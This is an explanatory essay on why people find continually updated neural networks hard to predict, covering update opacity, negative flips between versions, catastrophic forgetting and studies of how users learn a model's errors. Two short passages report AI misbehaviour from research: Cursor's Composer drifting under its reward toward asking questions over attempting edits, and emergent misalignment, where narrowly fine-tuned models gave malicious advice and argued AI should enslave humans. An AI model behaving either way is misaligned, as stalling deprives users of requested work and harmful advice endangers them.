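# Why people struggle to predict and judge neural networks that keep changing

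## What changes in a deployed network, and what its users have to judge

Many neural networks keep changing after their release. Developers retrain them on newer data or replace them with new versions, and a few products train on what their users did a couple of hours earlier. The people who depend on such a network have to predict its behavior, check its answers and explain its failures while it changes.

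Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters three findings, a, b and c, into a diagnostic system. The system returns diagnosis x, and the doctor treats the patient accordingly. The developer later updates the system. The doctor then enters a, b and c for a second patient, whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, and the system returns y. The update may have corrected an old mistake or introduced a new one, and the doctor cannot tell which from the two outputs. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for this inability to see how or why an update changed a system's behaviour.

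In a variant of the case where no time passes, two hospitals run copies of the same system, each retrained on its own patients. A doctor who works at both gets x at one and y at the other.

### Weights, training and errors

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The input might be the pixels of a scan or the words of a question encoded as numbers, and the output might represent a diagnosis or the next word of a reply. The numbers the network multiplies by are called its weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, typically has billions of them. The output depends on both the input and the weights, so the same scan can produce a different diagnosis if the weights change.

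A training program sets the network's weights by running the network on an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Nobody writes down a rule such as "if the fever has lasted five days, suspect pneumonia", so nobody can look up the rule that an update changed.

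Developers update a deployed network because its performance can decline even if the network stays the same. Its weights reflect its training data, and the world can change until it no longer matches that data, which researchers call dataset shift. In Hatherley's examples, a hospital replaces its records software and the same information arrives in a different format; wealthier people move into the neighbourhood and bring a different pattern of disease; or a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis and worried patients fill the clinic. Developers usually respond by retraining on recent data, but Hatherley cites findings that extra training data sometimes lowers overall accuracy, and that presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different network.

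After some months with the diagnostic system, the doctor has a mental model of how it behaves and when to rely on it. This model is largely a guess about the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. Some of the hardest inputs to place are edge cases, rare or unusual inputs on which a usually reliable system may fail. A patient with two diseases at once might be an edge case.

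An update changes which inputs a network gets wrong. An input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is called a negative flip, and negative flips can occur even when average accuracy improves. Suppose the old version diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and the new version 92. The developer can truthfully report a gain of two points, but anywhere from none to all of the new version's eight errors may be on patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly. For a doctor who had learned to rely on the system for those patients, the update makes it worse.

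Trust and reliance are also different, though everyday speech conflates them. Trust is a belief or attitude about how dependable a system is. Reliance is what a person does with an output, such as accepting or overriding it. A doctor who distrusts the system may still accept its answer at the end of a long shift because checking takes time. Accepting wrong outputs is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. A change to the network can alter that reliability overnight, so a user's trust can become miscalibrated through no fault of their own.

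### Anticipating, reconstructing, judging

Working with the diagnostic system involves three different tasks, and an update interferes with each of them in its own way.

One of the users' tasks is to anticipate the system's output. Before relying on the system for a particular patient, a doctor wants to know whether it handles such cases well. The doctor can judge this from experience only as long as the system behaves as it did when the doctor gained that experience.

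Users also have to investigate failures. If a patient is harmed, the hospital wants to know what the doctor entered, what the system returned, and whether it would return the same thing again. If the developer has since replaced that version, the hospital can't answer the last question by entering the same findings, because it would be testing a different system.

The remaining task is to judge whether the diagnosis now on the screen is any good. The doctor consulted the system partly because the answer was not obvious, so there may be nothing to compare the output with. Sometimes even the profession has no agreed standard. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or diagnostic test.

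### Schedules of updating

How often the doctor faces these problems depends on the network's update schedule. Hatherley takes three such schedules from earlier work on clinical prediction models.

Under conventional updating, nobody monitors the system closely. When a user complains or an occasional audit finds a problem, the developer gathers data, retrains the network and releases the result. Under dynamic updating, the developer monitors performance all the time, with automatic checks for drift, anomalies and bias, but still collects training data as needed and releases each update separately. Under continuous updating, the developer collects new data as part of normal practice, never stops monitoring and retraining, and aims to keep improving the system as well as to maintain it. Hatherley notes that this may blur the line between treating patients and doing research on them, which could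 call for stronger regulatory oversight.

For users, scheduled updates and constant retraining differ largely in whether a change has a date. A hospital can announce a yearly update and tell staff to double-check the system for a few weeks, but it can't single out a period for extra checks if the system retrains around the clock.

### Changes around fixed weights

For users, an update is any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs. This includes retraining, but also many changes to the parts of the system around the network that leave its weights the same.

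A chat assistant is the clearest example. Its developer puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's messages. The product may keep a memory, which is notes from earlier conversations that it inserts into later ones. It may also retrieve documents from the web or a company's files, and those documents change. Routing software decides which of several models or groups of servers handles a request, and serving software runs the network on particular chips.

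Faults in these outer layers can look like a worse model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces degraded answers from Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. InfoQ (2025) placed the bugs in the infrastructure, the routing logic and the compilation pipelines, which turn a model's code into instructions for the hardware.

The following spring brought another round of complaints, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes:

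- On March 4, 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting that governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model went on working with less and less record of why it had done what it had done. Users saw forgetfulness and repetition.
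- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls at 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then turned up a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line came out on April 20.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that none of this involved the model's weights. Each change reached a different share of users on different dates, so users reported different problems, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling these reports from the usual complaints.

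A model's output can also differ when nothing has changed, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave different answers to a repeated question at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Someone who gets different answers from a chat assistant on Monday and Tuesday therefore cannot conclude that it was updated.

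### How far present systems learn from use

People often say that AI systems "learn continuously". For most large assistants this is not literally true. Continual learning means training a network on new data as it arrives, instead of once before release, and it remains largely a research aim for language models. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described them as "largely static" after deployment, with a fixed date at which their knowledge stops. A user who corrects an assistant has not changed a single weight. The correction sits in the prompt, where the model processes it afresh with each request, and as *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (2026) explains, it is gone when the request ends. (A product with a memory can store the correction and insert it again later, which changes the outputs but not the network.)

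Users of these assistants instead get a quick succession of frozen models. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it replaced an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the Gemini app. People who had got used to Argon there were now using a different network in the same app.

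Overall scores give little idea of what such a switch feels like. Artificial Analysis put Neon one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on its general index. But on GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, Neon at high effort beat Carbon by five points, 33.4% to 28.4%. At an even higher effort setting, Neon scored only 28.0%.

Programmers who use a model through its API, the interface by which one program calls another, may not learn that the model has been switched, because a provider can point one model name at successive versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Outside tests like this one cannot show whether the provider changed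 the weights, the prompt or something else.

Some systems do train on live use. This is hard to avoid for recommenders, the networks that choose the next video or product to show. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *WeightRec* that new clicks keep arriving, popularity shifts, and the catalogue gains items the network has never processed.

The clearest accounts of the practice come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025 how those reactions become training data. The RL of the title is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing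 nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p exceeds one quarter. Training thus pushes the network to stay silent unless it has at least a 25% chance of being useful. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step. The model that came out of this made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor presented its method as unusual, since most other providers released a named model every few months.

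Cursor trained Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, in a similar loop. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor shipped a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor gathered billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live sessions, turned users' responses into rewards and adjusted all the model's weights. Because a new version could be worse than the last in unexpected ways, Cursor tested each one before release.

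During live training, Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. A programmer using Composer at the time could not have told whether a question was sensible or just a result of the flawed reward.

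Research prototypes go further. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights that caused them, without any conventional training. The edits raised its accuracy on unfamiliar problems by 6.6 points.

### Uncertain capability and complex output

In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why some of these systems are so much harder to work with than others. The first is uncertainty about what the system can do and how well. The second is the complexity of its output, which ranges from a yes or no to text of any length on any subject.

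Yang and colleagues sort systems into four levels. Level 1 systems, such as face detectors, learn from a self-contained set of data and produce a few fixed outputs. Level 4 systems, such as search engines, newsfeed rankers and recommenders, keep learning after release and produce open-ended outputs that adapt to the user. Yang and colleagues found it difficult to anticipate what a Level 4 system does reliably or when it is likely to fail. Designers can use simulators built from simple rules to try out a Level 1 or 2 product before it exists, but these simulators don't work for Levels 3 and 4.

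This framework is about designers, and it synthesizes earlier research with its authors' own projects and teaching. It includes no measurements of how well users predict anything, but its two sources of difficulty still apply fairly well to them. Uncertainty about a system's capability makes its output hard to anticipate, and the complexity of the output makes it hard to judge. Someone reconstructing a failure months later has to deal with both problems.

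The levels fit present systems less neatly because they tie the range of a system's outputs to the uncertainty of its capability, and the two can vary separately. *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), Yang's dissertation, uses a clinical decision-support system as its example of Level 1 and language generation as its example of Level 4. If a hospital lets its diagnostic system retrain continuously, the list of possible diagnoses stays short while the system's capability becomes uncertain. A chat assistant between releases has fixed weights but can produce almost any kind of output.

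Agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, add a further worry. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about an agent's actions and outputs from uncertainty about the objectives, constraints and capabilities that together govern its behaviour. These can shift while an agent is in use, whereas in older systems they stayed the same until a person deliberately changed them.

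## Why training on one thing changes behaviour on another

When Cursor adjusts Composer after a batch of coding sessions, it changes the weights the model will use for every other programmer's next request. A network uses the same weights for different kinds of input, so training that corrects one answer can unintentionally change others. Researchers call this interference.

### A single training step

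Take a network whose output for an input x is the number f(x). The gradient of that output, written ∇f(x), is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives how fast the output for x changes as that weight increases. Suppose the developer trains the network on x, wants the output to be t, and measures the loss as half the squared error, ½(f(x) − t)². One training step then changes the weights by

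Δw = −η (f(x) − t) ∇f(x),

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

Some other input, x′, played no part in this step, but its output depends on the same weights. To estimate how far that output moves, multiply each weight's change by the sensitivity of f(x′) to that weight, and add up the results:

Δf(x′) ≈ −η (f(x) − t) ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The last part, ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), is the overlap of the two gradients, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If the overlap is zero, the output for x′ barely changes. If it is positive, the output for x′ moves in the same direction as the output for x, and if it is negative, it moves in the opposite direction. The formula is a good approximation for small steps, but it isn't exact because the gradients change as the weights do.

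A small model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5. Its weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so the input (1, 1) scores 0.6 and gets a "yes". The developer then trains the model on the input (1, 0), which scores 0.5 but should score 0. In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input itself, here (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.4, the training step lowers the first weight by 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2, to 0.3, and leaves the second unchanged. The input (1, 1) now scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so its answer flips to "no". If "yes" was right, this is a negative flip, even though the same step improved the score for (1, 0) from 0.5 to 0.3.

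The input (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so its score stays at 0.1. The input (3, 1) overlaps with (1, 0) three times as much as (1, 1) does, and its score drops from 1.6 to 1.0, but its answer is still "yes". An answer flips only if its score crosses the threshold, so the input whose score changes most may not be the one whose answer flips.

In a linear model, it is easy to predict how training on one input will change the output for another, because two inputs overlap to the extent that they share features a person can see. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. Two inputs overlap if the network processes them in similar ways, which may have little to do with how similar they look to people. Two chest scans showing unrelated diseases might overlap heavily because the same machine produced them, while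 two that look alike to a radiologist might hardly overlap.

A developer who has the weights can calculate the overlap for any pair of inputs. But a real update takes thousands of steps on many examples, whose effects add up or cancel, and the gradients change along the way. The developer also doesn't know what users will enter next month. The doctor from the earlier example has neither the weights nor the training examples, so she can't calculate the overlap at all.

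### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that when they trained simple neural networks on one set of data and then on another, the networks lost much of what they had learned from the first, even if the second set was small. Roger Ratcliff found the same in 1990. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at first thought the many small weight changes made for new data might cancel out in their effect on old data, but in these experiments they did not.

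Modern language models can forget just as badly. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which a Mistral model underwent plain fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Accuracy on the new task reached 92.40%, but accuracy on the old task fell from 100% to 5.43%.

The damage depends partly on settings that users never hear about. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) examines fine-tuning on two small Llama models from Meta. One set-up gained 22.56 points on an instruction-following test and lost 25.92 points on earlier abilities. The set-ups that retained more differed only in learning rate and batch size, the number of examples used in each step. That fits the formula, in which the learning rate scales the change on every input, including those outside the training data.

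The most direct defence is replay. The developer mixes old examples in with the new ones, so that whenever a step damages the old answers, later steps can repair them. In the Mistral experiment, replay held accuracy on the old task at 97.83%, and the model learned the new task slightly better than without it. But on separate sets of prompts with strict requirements for the response, accuracy fell from 100% to 73.96% even with replay, so the near-perfect figure gives too rosy a picture of what survived. (Without replay it fell to 3.65%.)

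Replay also needs the old data, which a developer may no longer have or may not be allowed to keep. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found forgetting in all three kinds of reinforcement learning agent it trained on a sequence of tasks. Replaying stored experience helped one of them. But the paper explains that replay may not suit methods that learn only from the agent's current behaviour, because the stored experience comes from an outdated version of the agent and can push training in the wrong direction.

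The other main defence penalises changes to the weights. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. As *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) describes it, EWC estimates how important each weight was for the earlier task and then penalises later changes to the important ones, with no need to store old images. In symbols, training on the new task minimises

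L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is the weight's estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, learning without forgetting, keeps a frozen copy of the old network and trains the new one to keep its outputs close to the copy's.

EWC has had mixed results. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) trained a detector on a plant's boiler and then on two other tasks. Its F1 score on the boiler, which penalises missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 1.000 to 0.821. EWC barely reduced forgetting, which averaged 0.135 over the earlier tasks, compared with 0.139 with no defence. EWC did better in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which compared methods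 for detecting attacks on networked devices. It gave moderate protection but made the network worse at learning new attacks, while replay and another penalty method, SI, retained the most. The reinforcement-learning study suggests the same trade-off between retaining old tasks and learning new ones, since a larger λ restricts every later change to the network.

EWC may also fail to protect edge cases, because it averages each weight's importance over the old examples, and a rare input contributes little to that average. A weight that matters a great deal for one patient in ten thousand can therefore get a low importance score, which lets later training change it freely.

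Averages can also hide forgetting. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests updates to driving planners, the networks that choose a car's path. In its main experiment with one planner, an update changed whether the planner succeeded or failed in an average of 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it had trained on. The overall success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6.0 percentage points, because new successes offset most of the new failures.

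The choice of baseline can hide losses too. A common measure, backward transfer, compares the final score on each task with the score just after the network learned that task. Across twelve runs in one kind of simulated driving, *ContinualDrive* found a backward transfer of −0.007, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the final planners scored 0.135 below the original one, and someone who had been using the original would have experienced that full drop. Backward transfer missed nearly all of it because it had happened by the time the planner finished learning each task.

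### Negative flips between released versions

Those experiments retrain a single network under controlled conditions. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examine language models that companies have released, and ask whether anyone could predict which answers will get worse in a new version.

The comparison covered six pairs of old and new versions from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, nearly all with 7 to 9 billion weights. In five pairs, the new version is an ordinary successor to the old one. The sixth, Llama 2 to Llama 3, is a borderline case because Llama 2 is so much weaker that it gives few correct answers for Llama 3 to lose. The six benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model produced its most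 probable next word at every step, so random sampling does not explain the differences.

For each of the five ordinary updates, the table gives the negative flip rate, which is the percentage of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the compatibility score. The change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
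|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 (+2.1) | 29.1 (−0.6) | 28.3 (+1.8) | 27.4 (+8.2) | 24.7 (+14.2) |
| GPQA | 41.5 (+4.5) | 29.4 (+1.1) | 30.2 (+1.3) | 44.9 (+2.5) | 47.2 (+7.6) |
| GSM8K | 2.6 (+3.1) | 8.1 (+4.8) | 23.6 (+12.7) | 4.2 (+9.2) | 4.9 (+35.6) |
| MATH | 5.2 (+7.5) | 20.0 (+23.6) | 55.2 (+1.8) | 6.1 (+19.6) | 17.7 (+32.0) |
| HumanEval | 12.0 (+1.2) | 19.8 (+6.1) | 23.3 (+13.0) | 10.4 (+6.1) | 25.4 (+18.3) |
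| MBPP | 13.5 (+2.8) | 10.1 (+2.2) | 14.0 (+9.4) | 11.7 (+8.5) | 12.9 (+15.0) |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips. The size of the gain is a poor predictor of the size of the loss. Gemma improved by 35.6 points on GSM8K and lost 4.9% of its earlier successes, whereas Mistral improved by 1.8 points on MATH and lost 248 of its 449 earlier successes (55%). The GPQA row probably overstates the problem, because accuracy there was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the old version's correct answers were likely lucky guesses, and losing those matters little. The HumanEval row is based on only 10 to 17 flips per pair.

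The overlap formula does not directly describe all of these updates. Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 have layers of a different width from their predecessors, so the old and new weights don't correspond one to one, and no series of small steps turns the old network into the new one. Each new version is a separately built network, with different error boundaries from its predecessor.

Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs. Some of their signals need only one version of the model:

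- confidence, which is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, or the average log-probability of the tokens in a longer one;
- the gap in score between its two top choices;
- how widely the network spreads its attention over the input.

Others compare the two versions on the same question. They measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers or next words have changed, how much more or less probable a fixed answer has become, and how much the internal activations have changed.

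The new model's confidence takes little compute to obtain, so a signal was useful only if adding it to confidence improved the prediction of flips. Sheng and Lu scored each combination of signal and confidence by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that had stayed correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

No early-warning signal was best on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other signals rarely improved on it. On MATH, confidence scored only 0.57 to 0.68, and comparing the probabilities of the written-out solution helped for three of the five updates. The same comparisons helped most often on programming, where one line can make a fluent program fail even when the model is confident. For Gemma on HumanEval, confidence scored 0.42, slightly worse than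 chance. Even within one benchmark, the best signal changed from one update to the next, and combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

Low confidence in the old version partly predicted which multiple-choice questions would flip, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro. It was a weaker predictor on HumanEval's coding tasks, where scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. A programmer who had learned which tasks were hard for the old version would therefore have had little warning of which ones the new version would get wrong.

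These tests also rely on information that users lack, because they cover only questions the old version is known to have answered correctly. Without that information, the score for the new model's confidence dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. The shift in answer probabilities scored 0.94 to 1.00 at identifying flips among the old version's correct answers, but only because any change from a correct answer is a mistake. Over all questions, it scored 0.67 to 0.77. A user relying on it would be like Hatherley's doctor, able to tell that x had become y but not whether y was a correction or an error.

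Sheng and Lu used the signals to pick out the riskiest 10% of questions and sent those back to the old version of the model. Only one of the three cases they tested, Gemma on HumanEval, showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, switching to the old version corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

Most of these signals require access to the model's internals or its full output probabilities, so customers of a closed model could not compute all of them. Sheng and Lu did not examine how the weights had changed, and a method that did might predict more. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do.

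### Flips in judges and search systems

Newer models flip as well. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied language models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed, swapped in successive versions of the model, and compared the grades with human ones.

Yu and colleagues report that, with a simple prompt, regression rates ranged from 2.3%, for the step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, to 28.0%, for the step from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. They describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures rule that out. Exact agreement with the human graders fell from 55.80% to 35.63% on one set of queries and from 60.26% to 38.71% on the other, so the loss must be more than a third of the older model's correct grades. The 28.0%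 makes sense as a share of all the graded passages, which would mean a loss of nearly half of the older model's correct grades. These rates are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

The same switch to GPT-5 Mini raised agreement on the first set from 38.95% to 45.06% when the model graded by a detailed rubric instead. So whether the update helped depended on the customer's prompt, which the developer would normally not have tested.

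Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times to check for random variation. Overall agreement barely changed, but individual grades could still have varied randomly.

To find out what went wrong in the Gemini Flash family, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new versions' reasoning, and checked 50 of its diagnoses by hand. With the simple prompt, the most common fault was focusing on one keyword or side issue instead of the whole passage, which happened in 31.3% of regressions. With the rubric, the model reasoned soundly but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning in 18.3% of regressions.

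Replacing a system's search component can make it fail on queries it used to handle correctly, even if the language model's weights stay the same. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, a long-established keyword search method, with each of three neural retrievers, which match queries to passages by learned representations. Every replacement found relevant passages for more queries overall. But when only the top result counted, the replacements failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the queries that BM25 had served correctly.

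This swaps one system for another, so it measures the harm from a large change, not from a routine retraining. For comparison, Irankhah and Arif also slightly adjusted BM25's two settings. On one collection, with ten results per query, each adjustment broke 20 or 23 of 1,600 earlier successes, while the neural replacements broke 63 to 97.

### Emergent misalignment

Besides causing wrong answers, training can change a model's general conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models solely on programming examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and does not warn the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. This broader change did not appear when the researchers kept the code just as insecure but changed the reason for writing it,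 by having the user request it for a class on computer security.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result to be highly unexpected. This is a little weaker than the common retelling, in which the experts tried to predict the outcome and failed, because people can find a result surprising without having made a forecast. An ordinary user of a fine-tuned assistant has much less to go on than these specialists did.

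Later work makes the effect seem less mysterious, though it is still not easy to predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call the resulting misalignment "broad (yet uneven)" because it varies a good deal between test questions. The activations that a test question produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also found moderate to high overlap between how fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and how it shifted them on the test questions, even for questions with no visible connection to the training data.

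## How people learn where a fixed model fails

Users would find neural networks hard to predict even if developers never updated them. Someone using a fixed model sees some of its answers, learns that a few were wrong, and has to infer from these which later answers to accept. Researchers have tested how well people do this, sometimes with artificial systems so simple that the experimenters knew exactly where the errors were.

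### The Marvin game

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment set on an imaginary assembly line. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes roll past, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player can either accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and pressing the button earns nothing. The player sees the result before the next object arrives.

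If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents,

which is positive only when p is above 80%. Suppose Marvin is right on exactly 80% of objects. A player who always accepts earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents, the same as a player who always presses the button. A player who knows which objects Marvin gets wrong accepts the rest and earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. All of that money comes from knowing the error boundary. Knowing Marvin's overall accuracy, the figure a developer would normally publish, earns the player nothing.

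Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who clicked carelessly. This would also have excluded anyone who tried hard but never found the boundary, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well people learn.

On average, the remaining players moved closer to the best possible score as the rounds went on. One player, for example, gradually learned when to override Marvin, which was wrong about small circles of any colour and right about everything else. The player lost money by accepting Marvin's answer on a small red circle, and began overriding it on small red circles. The player then wrongly accepted its answers on small blue circles several times before overriding those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, the player arrived at the rule that explained all the losses, which was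 to distrust Marvin on small circles of any colour. The player made most of these mistakes before round 45.

The player's early rule was too narrow, so the player missed some of Marvin's errors and lost 16 cents on each. A rule can also be too broad. Someone who distrusted Marvin on every small object would never have lost money, but would have given up 4 cents on each small square.

### What makes an error boundary learnable

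Players earned more when the boundary was simple, with Marvin failing on one combination of features, such as red squares, rather than two, such as red squares and small circles. But for a given number of visible features, scores rose as a single combination grew longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A longer combination also describes fewer objects, so scores may have risen simply because Marvin was wrong less often.

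Players also generally scored lower when they saw more features per object, even though extra features can make a real system more accurate. If each object has three features with two possible values each, a player has 12 possible two-feature rules to consider, compared with 60 if each object has six such features.

Irregularity was the most damaging property of Marvin's errors. In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. Bansal and colleagues then loosened this pattern in three ways. The table shows how often Marvin was wrong in each version and what accepting its answer would earn on average in the game.

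| Wrong on objects that fit the rule | Wrong on other objects | Accepting when the rule fits | Accepting otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

When Marvin was never wrong outside the rule, the share of players choosing the best action climbed towards 100%. Learning was harder at 70%, where fewer than half the players trusted Marvin in more of the rounds it got right. When Marvin also made occasional errors outside the rule, the share stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may be part of the reason, since a player who was too cautious in that version gave up only a cent per object. The inference was also harder, because any single loss might have been a clue to the rule or might have meant nothing.

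The boundary between a model's successes and failures can follow a clear rule and still look irregular to the user. Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor and a diagnostic system often work from different information. The doctor may know that a patient skips their medicine, which isn't in the records, while the system may have the latest test results. Similarly, if a network fails on chest scans from one machine, its errors follow an exact rule, but they would look random to a radiologist who never considers which machine a scan came from.

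Marvin stayed the same throughout these games, though the same group also ran an experiment that updated it partway through.

### Extending one answer to another question

A player could see every kind of object Marvin would ever handle. A chat assistant accepts any question, so its users can't see every kind and have to guess how it will handle new questions from the ones they have tried.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these guesses. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey gathered 18,972 such judgments on 79 kinds of task, ranging from law and chemistry to tracking footballers as they swap positions.

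For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. For example, seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom did not change what they expected of it in arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small, older language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and concentrated the survey on those. BERT could also estimate how people would react to pairs that no participant had judged. By its estimates, people revise their expectations with a probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. For example, people don't become more confident that a model can answer a hard chemistry question when it gets a simple question about colours right, but they do become less confident when it gets the colour question wrong.

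Some of these inferences about Llama 2 were badly wrong. It correctly calculated a quantity in an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It tracked one set of position swaps on a football team but failed on another with almost the same wording. In each case, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that Llama 2 would also get the other question right.

A more capable model can serve its users worse if they overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Users of the first model notice its limits and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users of the second conclude that it can do mathematics. If they give it ten questions of each of the three types, it gets only 20 out of 30 right.

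To find out whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them by how well people's expectations matched their performance. Let b be a person's estimate that the model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score for that question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

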